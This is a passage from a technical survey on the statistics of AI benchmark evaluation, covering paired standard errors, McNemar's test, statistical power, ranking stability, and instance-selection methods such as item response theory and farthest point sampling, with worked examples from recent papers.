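The covariance is zero when the models answer separate batches and positive when they tend to get the same instances right. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' results on popular benchmarks. For two models of similar accuracy, a correlation of r multiplies the standard error of the gap by √(1 − r), so correlations in that range reduce it by 16% to 45% without requiring any extra questions.

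Testing two models on the same batch does not cancel the effect of instances that suit one model better than the other. Suppose A gets 80% of chart questions and 50% of photo questions right, while B gets 60% and 70%. If half the pool is charts, both models score 65% on it. But a batch of 100 with 60 charts gives A an expected lead of four points, and an evaluator who reuses that batch for every comparison repeats the same advantage. The paired standard error described below accounts for this chance variation in the mix of questions, and stratifying by question type removes it. Neither method helps if the pool has the wrong mix for the intended use.

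*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a large effect of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that about 430 independent questions would normally be enough to detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and treating each subject as a cluster raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has.

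*Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) reports that two models ranked in opposite orders on two video benchmarks. InternVL2-8B beat Qwen2-VL-7B by 6.5 points on MVBench, but Qwen2-VL led 64.4% to 60.3% on Video-MME. The evidence for a real reversal is weak because the 95% interval for the Video-MME gap just includes zero. Lee also excluded 53 questions for which Qwen2-VL gave no valid answer. Counting them as wrong would lower its score to about 59% and might erase its lead.

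### The standard error from two counts

When every result is right or wrong, only the instances on which the models disagree affect the gap. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. The difference between the models is +1 on b instances, −1 on c instances and 0 on the rest, so the average difference is (b − c)/n. The average squared difference is (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

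(b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n²

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose A scores 62% and B scores 55% on the same 100 instances:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 47 | 15 | 62 |
| A wrong | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The gap is 7 points, with a standard error of √(23 − 0.49)/100, or 4.7 points. The 95% interval, from −2.3 to 16.3 points, includes zero, so this batch does not establish that A is better.

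An evaluator who ignored the pairing would combine the models' own standard errors of 4.9 and 5.0 points into √(4.9² + 5.0²) = 7.0 points, and the interval would run from −6.6 to 20.6. Getting down to 4.7 points with separate batches would take about 2.15 times as many instances per model. Kotawala found the same median ratio in 40 comparisons of text models. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula in fact assumes pairing.)

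Few papers publish b and c. When a paper doesn't, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on text benchmarks, that the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to that of one model's score. In the example, the standard error is 4.7 points for the gap and 4.9 points for A's score.

When answers can earn partial credit, the evaluator can subtract model B's score from model A's on each instance. The standard error of the mean difference is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of instances. For macro F1, the bootstrap works if the evaluator resamples both models' results on each instance together.

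### An exact test for few disagreements

The normal approximation can fail even in a large batch if the models rarely disagree. Suppose that among 100 instances, there are four that only A gets right and none that only B gets right. The formula gives an interval for A's lead of 0.2 to 7.8 points and the bootstrap gives one of 1 to 8, so both exclude zero. Yet if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight.

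McNemar's exact test generalizes this calculation. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ

Here m = b + c, k is the smaller of b and c, and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. If the result exceeds 1, p is 1. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

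The split of 15 to 8 gives p = 0.21. A would have to win at least 17 of the 23 disagreements to reach significance. With fewer than six disagreements, no split is significant. A lead of one question gives p = 1 however many disagreements there are. Molmo2-4B leads Molmo2-8B by one question in the robustness study by Saxena and colleagues, so p = 1 for that comparison.

Small numbers of disagreements are common. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a text-only study of email agents, made 114 such comparisons on one dataset. The median comparison had 18 disagreements, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests agents on instrument design, publishes these counts with its p-values so that readers can see how few cases a difference depends on.

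The exact test is somewhat too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.15 in the example. The exact test is only slightly less likely to detect a real difference. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, tests designed to detect a real difference 80% of the time did so 76% of the time with the exact version and 79% with mid-p. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on medical scanners, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and the normal approximation otherwise.

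Arawjo recommends pairing the test with an interval from the Bonett–Price method, which adds 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to n before applying the earlier formulas. For the four-to-none split, the interval runs from −0.7 to 8.6 points and includes zero, which agrees with the exact test.

### Reading error bars

Two models' error bars can overlap even when there is good evidence that one model is better, though readers often treat overlap as a tie. Suppose the earlier example had 500 instances with the same proportions, so that b is 75 and c is 40. A's interval, 57.7% to 66.3%, overlaps B's, 50.6% to 59.4%. But the interval for the gap runs from 2.8 to 11.2 points, which is good evidence that A is better.

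The University of Edinburgh course note *Error bars* gives an extreme case. If model A's error is 0.1 lower than model B's on every one of 1,000 test cases, A is almost certainly better, even if each model's average error has a standard error of 0.5.

Error bars of one standard error make gaps between models look more certain than they are, because they are about half as wide as 95% intervals. They contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) criticizes AI companies for using these bars, often without labeling them.

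The table gives the p-value when two models' bars just touch, assuming both models have the same standard error and the normal approximation holds.

| Correlation between the models' results | Bars of one standard error | 95% bars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate batches) | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |

If two models are tested on separate sets of instances, chance alone can easily leave a gap between their one-standard-error bars. If they are tested on the same instances, such a gap may be strong or weak evidence of a real difference, depending on how correlated the two models' scores are across instances, which the chart doesn't show. Plotting the difference between the models' scores with its 95% interval avoids the problem.

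Two models may still differ when the interval includes zero. In the 100-instance example, the data are compatible with a 16-point lead for A. To support the claim that two models are about equal, an evaluator can choose a margin in advance and test whether the data rule out larger gaps. Lee ran this test for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Video on MVBench questions, with a black screen in place of each video. The result supported a gap of less than five points (p = 0.031).

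### How many instances a 3-point gap needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that 80% of observed gaps get that far. If the models disagree on a share D of instances and the true gap is δ, the required number is

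n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. For a 3-point gap and disagreement on 20% of instances, this gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,740 instances.

A 20% disagreement rate is realistic for some multimodal comparisons. InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL disagreed on 86 of Lee's 462 MVBench questions, or 18.6%. The required number of instances grows almost in proportion to the disagreement rate, from about 860 at 10% to 3,500 at 40%. An evaluator can estimate the rate by running both models on a small pilot batch. *The Cost of Language* (2026), a study of multimodal models, points out that a standard calculator for independent groups gives the wrong answer when both models run on the same instances. With separate batches, two models near 60% accuracy would need about 4,200 instances each.

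In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes only 969 questions, and so advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. But the calculation assumes that each question's score is the probability the model gives to the right answer, which varies less than a right-or-wrong score.

At 20% disagreement, common batch sizes compare as follows:

| Instances | Chance of detecting a true 3-point gap | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time (points) |
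|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 12.1 |
| 500 | 32% | 5.6 |
| 869 (Saxena and colleagues' MMBench batch) | 51% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 3.9 |
| 1,740 | 80% | 3.0 |
| 4,329 (their full MMBench pool) | 99% | 1.9 |

With a batch of 100, the 3-point gap would go undetected nine times out of ten. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be about 9 points, three times the true one, so significant results from small batches tend to exaggerate the difference.

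If only the scores on the 4,329 MMBench instances matter, the correction for a limited pool lowers the requirement from 1,740 to about 1,240.

Averaging repeated answers also makes smaller gaps detectable. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, or 8 points with pairing. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per question lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

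Even very large benchmarks may be too small to separate neighbours on a leaderboard. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small to detect with 80% power using 12,032 questions, even before allowing for clustering by subject. In the 40 other comparisons, every gap of 2 points or less was too small to detect with 80% power, and every gap above 5 points was large enough. One of the small gaps was 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the normal approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. If the true gap were that size, a repeat with the same number of new questions would find a significant difference only about half the time.

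## Measuring how often the ranking changes

A paired test compares two models, but a leaderboard ranks many. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a new batch of test instances can reverse the order within any pair. Evaluators measure how often this happens in several ways, and the same ranking can look reliable by one measure and unreliable by another.

### Five measures on five models

Suppose five models have these scores on a large pool: A 85.1%, B 85.0%, C 60.0%, D 35.1% and E 35.0%. An evaluator draws many batches of 100 instances. C is about 25 points from its neighbours, so it almost always comes third. A and B are nearly tied, so each leads in about half of the batches, and D and E swap places just as often. If we ignore exact ties and the two swaps are unrelated, four orders turn up about equally often:

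| Order in the batch | Pairs that agree with the pool (of 10) | Kendall's tau | Adjacent pairs that agree (of 4) | Exact order kept | First place kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 10 | 1.0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| B A C D E | 9 | 0.8 | 3 | no | no |
| A B C E D | 9 | 0.8 | 3 | no | yes |
| B A C E D | 8 | 0.6 | 2 | no | no |
| Average | 90% | 0.8 | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair:

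tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on the order of half of the pairs of models, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The share of agreeing pairs is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

Adjacent pairs are models next to each other in the pool ranking, such as A and B or B and C. They are usually the hardest to separate.

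A bootstrap rank interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of a single model's ranks when the evaluator ranks all the models on each bootstrap resample. Here the intervals would be about 1 to 2 for A and B, 3 to 3 for C, and 4 to 5 for D and E.

Tau is high, at 0.8, even though the batches give no useful evidence about whether A is better than B. Adding five models, all far below E and far from each other, raises tau to 0.96, because there are now 45 pairs and still only one changes order on average. A still ranks above B in only about half the batches. A description such as the "complete change in rankings" on VPBench is also hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

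### Why the exact order rarely survives

In *PubTables-v2*, Smock, Sokolov and colleagues (2025) tested how well models extract tables from pages of scientific articles. They took stored results for 7,680 pages, drew 1,000 subsamples at each of seven sizes, and compared each subsample's ranking with the full one. With 63 pages, about 90% of all model pairs were in the same order as in the full ranking, but only 67% of adjacent pairs were, and the whole ranking matched in under 1% of subsamples. With 4,000 pages, 90% of adjacent pairs were in the same order, and the whole ranking matched in 33% of subsamples.

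A ranking keeps its exact order only if every adjacent pair keeps its order. The page-level results list 13 systems, which form 12 adjacent pairs. If each pair independently had a 67% chance of keeping its order, all 12 would do so 0.67¹² = 0.8% of the time. With a 90% chance, they would do so 28% of the time. Both figures are close to the published results, so a long leaderboard can easily lose its exact order even when each adjacent pair is fairly likely to keep its own.

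Some of these pairs are almost impossible to separate. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 91.06 and GPT-5.4 scores 91.02 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 100. If the difference between their scores on a page has a standard deviation of 10 points, then by the power calculation from the previous section, detecting a true gap of 0.04 points 80% of the time would take 7.85 × 10² / 0.04², or about 490,000 pages.

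Smock and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation needs large test sets. They attribute the instability to the variety of tables in the data, "not merely small-sample noise", but variety among the pages is what produces small-sample noise. More pages would help separate models a point or two apart. For the two models at 91, it makes more sense to report a tie.

### Two steadier benchmarks

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more stable ranking. Its benchmark has 1,157 questions about images, and a model must both answer the question and mark the part of the image that supports its answer. The researchers ranked 14 models on 1,000 draws of each size and compared each ranking with the ranking on the full benchmark. The last column below converts their tau values into swapped pairs.

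| Questions drawn | Mean tau | Average number of swapped pairs (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.930 | 3.2 |
| 250 | 0.967 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.986 | 0.6 |
| 750 | 0.994 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

Every changed order has at least one swapped pair, so an average of 0.3 swapped pairs means that the order stayed exactly the same in at least 70% of the draws of 750.

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another stable result, this time for first place. The benchmark shows a model two screenshots of a web page and asks what changed. The paper ranks 13 models by the share of 3,900 real changes each found, then repeats the ranking on 200 subsamples at each of several sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept first place in at least 99.5% of subsamples, even at the smallest size of 390 screenshot pairs.

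What matters for any two models is the gap between them divided by the standard error of that gap. Under the normal approximation:

| Gap divided by its standard error | Chance that a new batch keeps the order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

In DiffSpot, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 40.7% of the changes and Kimi K2.5, in second place, found 36.4%. The standard error of this gap is about 2.4 points for 390 screenshot pairs, by Wang's rule of thumb for paired gaps with the correction for a limited pool. So Kimi should score higher than Gemini in about 3% of simple random draws.

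The published figure is lower, probably in part because every subsample contained the same number of cases from each combination of change type and difficulty. Stratifying by subject seemed to help little earlier, but the categories here differ greatly. Gemini found 87% of the changes that shifted whole rows of content, while no model found more than 27% of the changes to colour gradients.

First place is also the easiest position in this ranking to get right. GPT-5.4 found 30.5% of the changes and Qwen3.5-VL-397B found 30.1%, so a batch of 390 would put those two in the right order only slightly more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues also tracked how often the exact order stayed the same, but they don't report the figure.

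Large score gaps also explain much of VISTAQA's high tau. Its five best models score between 39.6 and 45.5, and the other nine score 29.0 or lower, so at least 45 of the 91 pairs of models differ by more than ten points.

The typical gap between neighbours in the ranking is about two to three points in both VISTAQA and PubTables-v2. But the closest neighbours are almost 0.6 points apart in VISTAQA and only 0.04 apart in PubTables-v2, and one nearly tied pair is enough to make the exact order unreliable. PubTables-v2 also weights each table by its number of cells, so a few pages with large tables can change a score substantially, which increases the standard error of every gap.

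### Rank intervals that span ten places

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives rank intervals for a contest in which 27 teams built systems to find false statements in text about images. The intervals come from resampling the test results 25,000 times for each language. On the measure used to order the English leaderboard, the winning team, TÜRKSAT, had an average rank of 2.9 and an interval from 1 to 10. The fifth-placed team's interval ran from 1 to 15.

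The leaderboard also has a column called "P(> next)", which the paper defines in two opposite ways. In the text, it is the probability that a team outranks the team one place below, but in the table caption, it is the probability that the lower team does better.

Only the caption's definition fits the numbers, because TÜRKSAT has the higher score but a value of 0.45. It therefore seems to have beaten the runner-up in about 55% of resamples. But the caption wrongly treats values of 0.95 or more as robust separation. If the column gives the lower team's chance of winning, robust separation means a value near zero. Under either definition, the top two English teams are close to a tie.

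The rank intervals are probably too wide. One of the contest's baselines marks nothing as false, so it scores 1 on an item with no marked errors and 0 on any other item. Its average on the 1,201 English items is 15.5%, for which the accuracy formula gives a 95% interval of ±2.0 points. The published interval runs from 3% to 30%. Vázquez and colleagues don't state how many items each resample contained, but resamples of 28 items would produce about that width. On another measure, the baseline has the same average but an interval from 7% to 25%, so the resample size may also have differed between measures.

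If the resamples were that small, the intervals describe a much smaller contest than the real one. With all 1,201 items, TÜRKSAT's score would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. TÜRKSAT leads the runner-up by 0.8 points and the tenth team by 10.9. The order of the top few teams would still be uncertain, as it was for the leaders in *Pothen*, but TÜRKSAT would have almost no chance of finishing tenth.

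### A subset must agree with the set that contains it

PubTables-v2, VISTAQA and DiffSpot, like *SEAL*, compare subsets with the full set that contains them. This makes a ranking look more stable than it is, because agreement has to rise as the subset grows, even if the full ranking is due to chance.

Suppose two models are equally good, and one of them leads on the full benchmark by luck. If a random subset contains a share f of the benchmark, the chance that it puts the same model ahead is approximately

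1/2 + arcsin(√f) / π

with the angle in radians. The formula follows from the correlation between the gap on the subset and the gap on the full set, which is √f when the instances are independent.

| Share of the benchmark in the subset | Agreement with the full benchmark | Agreement between two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | not possible |
| 100% | 100% | not possible |

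The agreement in the middle column rises to 100% although there is no real difference to find.

This undermines DiffSpot's conclusion that its benchmark is just large enough for a stable ranking. Zhang and colleagues base that conclusion on the lower end of the 95% range for tau, which first reaches 0.99 at 100 cases per category. But 100 cases per category is the whole benchmark, so tau has to be 1 there. If they had collected 200 cases per category, the same test would have shown perfect agreement at 200. The result for first place at 390 cases is much less affected, because those draws contain only a tenth of the benchmark.

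A fairer test compares the rankings from two disjoint batches and repeats this with new shuffles of the pool. This shows directly whether two teams using their own batches would rank the models in the same order. Each batch can contain at most half of the pool. The two rankings will usually agree less with each other than either would with the true ranking, because both batches are noisy.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) use comparisons of this kind for text-only benchmarks in *BenchBrowser*. Their tool searches existing benchmarks for questions relevant to a particular use. They ranked eight models on the questions it found and on a random subset of a specialised benchmark of the same size, so neither set of questions contained the other. As a check, they also report correlations between equal-sized subsets of the same benchmark.

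Their main measure, however, reintroduces the bias. It starts with the tau between a subset and the full specialised benchmark and subtracts the tau between the two equally large sets. Shared instances and a less noisy full ranking raise the first tau, so the difference would tend to be positive even if both sets measured the same skill. The correlation between two separate subsets would be a better starting point.

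An evaluator can test stability at a benchmark's full size with the bootstrap, which draws questions with replacement, so the resampled ranking can differ from the original. Nasr Azadani and colleagues did this with 5,000 resamples and found a mean tau of 0.990, or about 0.5 swapped pairs, roughly ten times as many as in their draws of 1,000 questions without replacement. For rankings within a single task or type of image, mean tau was as low as 0.91.

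### Turning pairwise results into tied groups

To find which differences in an unstable ranking readers can trust, the evaluator can run the paired test on every pair of models and treat two models as tied when the test finds no significant difference between them.

Running many tests creates a new problem. If 14 models were equally good, 91 tests at the 5% level would produce four or five false differences on average. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false difference to 5%, and it works even though the tests share models and instances:

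1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. With m tests, compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its limit. That difference and all the later ones are not significant.

Suppose five models score V 82%, W 80%, X 76%, Y 70% and Z 69% on the same 500 instances, and each pair disagrees on 20% of them. The standard error of each gap is then about 2 points. The normal approximation gives these results for the ten pairs:

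| Pair | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V–Z, V–Y, W–Z, W–Y | 10 to 13 | below 0.00001 | 0.0050 to 0.0071 | yes |
| X–Z | 7 | 0.0004 | 0.0083 | yes |
| V–X | 6 | 0.002 | 0.0100 | yes |
| X–Y | 6 | 0.002 | 0.0125 | yes |
| W–X | 4 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | no |
| V–W | 2 | 0.32 | not reached | no |
| Y–Z | 1 | 0.62 | not reached | no |

Without the correction, W would have counted as better than X.

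The tied groups are V and W, W and X, and Y and Z. W belongs to two groups because it is tied with both V and X, although V is significantly better than X. A single column of ranks can't show this overlap. Some leaderboards give each group a letter, so W would have both "a" and "b".

A range of ranks also works. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. The ranges here are:

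| Model | Score | Groups | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 82% | a | 1–2 |
| W | 80% | a, b | 1–3 |
| X | 76% | b | 2–3 |
| Y | 70% | c | 4–5 |
| Z | 69% | c | 4–5 |

These ranges are meant to hold for all the models at once, unlike bootstrap rank intervals computed separately for each model. If none of the significant results is a mistake, every model's true rank lies within its range.

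An evaluator who chooses a smaller set of comparisons before seeing the scores can use a less strict limit. Comparing one new model with 13 existing ones takes 13 tests, so the strictest limit is 0.05/13 = 0.0038 instead of 0.05/91 = 0.0005. An evaluator who picks the leader from the scores and then tests it against the rest still needs to correct for all 91 pairs, because any of the 14 models could have come first by luck.

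## Choosing instances by a rule instead of at random

When models are tested on only a few instances, the random error in a score can be larger than the gaps between the models. Some researchers therefore choose the instances deliberately, hoping to find a small set that ranks models as the full benchmark would. Some rules use only the images and questions, while others need stored answers from models already tested on the benchmark.

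### Spreading the instances out

*Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki and Ozawa, 2025) uses farthest point sampling. The method works on features, lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to each instance so that similar instances get similar numbers.

1. Compute image features with the network CLIP and text features with the network DeBERTa, and join the two lists.
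2. Pick one instance at random.
3. For each remaining instance, measure the distance to the nearest one already picked.
4. Add the instance with the largest such distance, and repeat from step 3 until the set is large enough.

This method requires no model answers in advance. Suzuki and Ozawa picked 1,000 of the 93,996 instances in 26 benchmarks, or about 1%. They compared the resulting ranking of 27 models with each model's average rank over the 26 full benchmarks. Over three trials, the mean rank correlation was 0.969, versus 0.836 for random draws of the same size.

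Most of that advantage probably comes from the mix of benchmarks. The average rank counts every benchmark equally, but the random draws took more instances from larger benchmarks. When Suzuki and Ozawa drew only from the half of the benchmarks that agreed best with the average rank, random sampling reached 0.964 and farthest point sampling 0.969. On the other half, they reached 0.701 and 0.726. A fairer baseline would draw about 38 random instances from each benchmark, but Suzuki and Ozawa don't report one.

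Even 0.969 leaves room for many changes in order. The measure is Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. With 27 models, a rank correlation of 0.969 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of 1.9 places, and 0.836 to a shift of 4.5. Three of the models had average ranks of 13.08, 13.15 and 13.19, so a shift of two places could easily reorder them.

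### An early version in LMMs-Eval

LMMs-Eval Lite, which Zhang and colleagues released with their toolkit in 2024, uses the same greedy procedure under the name k-center selection. It also starts from a random instance, but it takes its text features from a different network and selects instances from each dataset separately. It cuts 15 datasets from 90,223 instances to 9,134. More than half of the 9,134 come from five datasets that it keeps whole, including MME, where scores on a reduced set correlated poorly with the full scores.

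To test the method, Zhang and colleagues correlated reduced and full scores across six versions of one model, LLaVA. The correlation was 0.98 on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, using 300 of its 3,088 instances, and 0.87 on SEED-Bench, using 700 of 17,990. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for a linear correlation of 0.87 runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. They compare the method with two other selection rules but show no random baseline and don't report the number of seeds. They present the reduced set as a quick signal during training, not as a way to fully compare model families.

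Spreading instances out can also bias the score, because it gives unusual instances extra weight. Suppose 90% of a pool is photos and 10% is diagrams. Model A gets 80% of the photos and 40% of the diagrams right, and model B gets 70% and 60%. A leads by 76% to 69% on the whole pool, but B leads by 65% to 60% on a selected set that is half diagrams. Weighting each selected instance by the number of pool instances it represents would reduce this bias.

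### Choosing questions by what they reveal

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In a common version,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3.

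*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) extends this to questions with images. Its method, M3IRT, needs answers from other models in four formats: image and text together, image only, text only, and neither, with only instructions or answer options. M3IRT divides each model's ability into a base part, an image part, a text part and a cross-modal part that counts only when both inputs are present, and it divides each question's difficulty the same way. A question has high "cross-modal difficulty" if seeing both inputs helps much more than expected from the separate benefits of each.

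M3IRT then chooses questions for a new model one at a time:

1. Start with a guess at the model's abilities.
2. Pick the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about those abilities the most.
3. Record the answer, update the abilities, and return to step 2.

A simpler variant, M2IRT, adds the parts into a single ability value and picks the question with the largest a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's predicted chance of answering correctly. Questions that the model will almost certainly get right or wrong therefore add little.

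Uebayashi and colleagues tested 24 models on MMMU and MathVista, and 23 on SEED-Bench. They mixed in artificial bad questions, made by swapping images and texts between questions, and compared the estimated rankings with those on the original benchmarks. They ran 24 experiments, leaving out one model at a time. The table gives the rank correlations when each method used 10% of the questions:

| Benchmark | M3IRT | M2IRT | Random |
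|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| MathVista | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

With 24 models, a correlation of 0.89 means that a model typically shifts by about three places, although Uebayashi and colleagues describe the result as nearly reconstructing the original ranking.

The design also favours a method that avoids bad questions. On MMMU, increasing the random draw from 10% to 50% of the pool raised its correlation only from 0.77 to 0.81, so the bad questions were a bigger problem than the small sample. The amount of contamination is unclear, because the paper describes half of each pool as artificial, but random draws contained only about 30% artificial questions. On a fourth benchmark, of two-option questions, both new methods ranked models less accurately than the baselines, even though they picked fewer artificial questions.

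The method can require more answers than it saves. On a 1,000-question benchmark, 24 models and four formats require 96,000 answers. Testing a new model on 10% of the questions saves 900, so without stored answers, the method reduces the total only after about 107 new models. *DatBench* notes that item response methods typically need large tables of answers to give stable estimates. M3IRT may need fewer. On MMMU, Uebayashi and colleagues fitted it to 10% of the model–question pairs and reached a correlation above 0.84 using 3% of the questions. If 10% of the 96,000 answers were enough in the example above, the method would reduce the total after about 11 new models.

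Because each model gets its own questions, an evaluator also can't compare models directly on the same questions and has to rely on their estimated abilities. Some of these estimates look odd. On MMMU, the estimated abilities of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B add up to more than those of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How many instances a benchmark could drop

In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how far random sampling could shrink 18 multimodal benchmarks. For each subset size, they drew 100 random subsets and averaged the correlation between each subset's ranking of the models and the full benchmark's ranking. They did this separately for the 50 strongest and 50 weakest models.

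They set the threshold at a correlation of 0.95 and conclude that many benchmarks could drop at least half of their instances. Ranking the weakest models took fewer instances than ranking the strongest. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, ranking the strongest models took nearly 80% of the instances. Predicting the models' performance rather than their order took over 90% of the instances on average.

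As in the other subset tests, overlap with the full set inflates these correlations. If scores on two separate halves of a benchmark have a linear correlation of h and vary equally across models, each half's correlation with the full set is √((1 + h)/2). A correlation of 0.95 with the full set therefore means a correlation of only about 0.81 between the halves, so the half that seems redundant still adds a lot of information about how the models rank. The average over 100 draws also doesn't show how bad an unlucky draw can be.

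### The smallest gap that a small set can rank

A rank correlation over models of very different strength is weak evidence of how well a small test set ranks models of similar strength. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore measured the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which a small set orders two models correctly at least 80% of the time. They tested four selection rules and two kinds of random sampling on four text benchmarks. In the main experiments, they used up to 300 models to choose the questions and 50 others to test the choice, and repeated this 50 times with new splits.

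With ten questions, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. (The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-bench Hard, but the detailed results give 6.) On MMLU, the smallest gap that could be ranked reliably was 12.5 points with tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory, and 20 with random sampling.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the set grows. These are the smallest gaps on MMLU-Pro, from a longer run of 100 repetitions:

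| Questions | Random | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 4.1 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |

Anchor Points groups questions that models tend to answer alike and picks one from each group. With about 250 questions or more, or 200 on the smaller GPQA, random sampling was competitive with the selection rules, and the smallest gap was 2 points or less. Using more models to choose the questions helped less than adding even a few questions.

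Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a gap of only about 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for finding a significant difference equally often. With 100 random questions and models that disagree on 20% of them, a correct ranking requires a gap of 3.8 points, close to the 4.4 in the table, and a significant difference requires 12.1.

Yauney and colleagues also compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the model pairs differed by at most 5 points. With 25 questions, no method could reliably rank those pairs. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably rank only models that differed by at least 2 points, which left out 21% of the pairs.

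### Choosing the best of many random draws

*Random Is Almost Enough?* compares selection rules with random sampling on 16 multimodal benchmarks. It also introduces BestRand, which runs a few "probe" models on a random pool, draws many candidate subsets from that pool, and keeps the one whose average probe scores are closest to those of the whole pool. The table shows the average error in points when each method estimates a model's full score:

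| Method | 2% of instances | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.89 | 2.94 | 0.98 |
| BestRand | 6.16 | 2.61 | 0.84 |
| ZipBench | 6.10 | 3.28 | 1.09 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.58 | 2.88 | 1.36 |
| Anchor Points | 8.18 | 6.66 | 5.07 |

Random sampling is hard to beat here. At 10%, BestRand helps about as much as adding a quarter more random instances, so it saves money only if the probe runs cost less than testing every model on those extra instances.

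BestRand mainly guards against batches that are unusually hard or easy for every model. Averaging over more models doesn't remove this error, because models tend to fail on the same instances. For models near 50% accuracy whose results correlate at 0.5, one model's score on 100 instances has a standard error of 5.0 points, and the average score of an unlimited number of such models would still have a standard error of 3.5 points. But much of this shared error cancels when models are compared on the same instances, so BestRand's advantage in estimating scores may not carry over to rankings.

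Anchor Points estimates scores poorly even with half the instances, yet on 100 MMLU-Pro questions it ranked models with similar scores slightly better than random sampling did. An evaluator should therefore judge a rule by how well it estimates scores or ranks models, depending on which they need.

### New models and fixed sets

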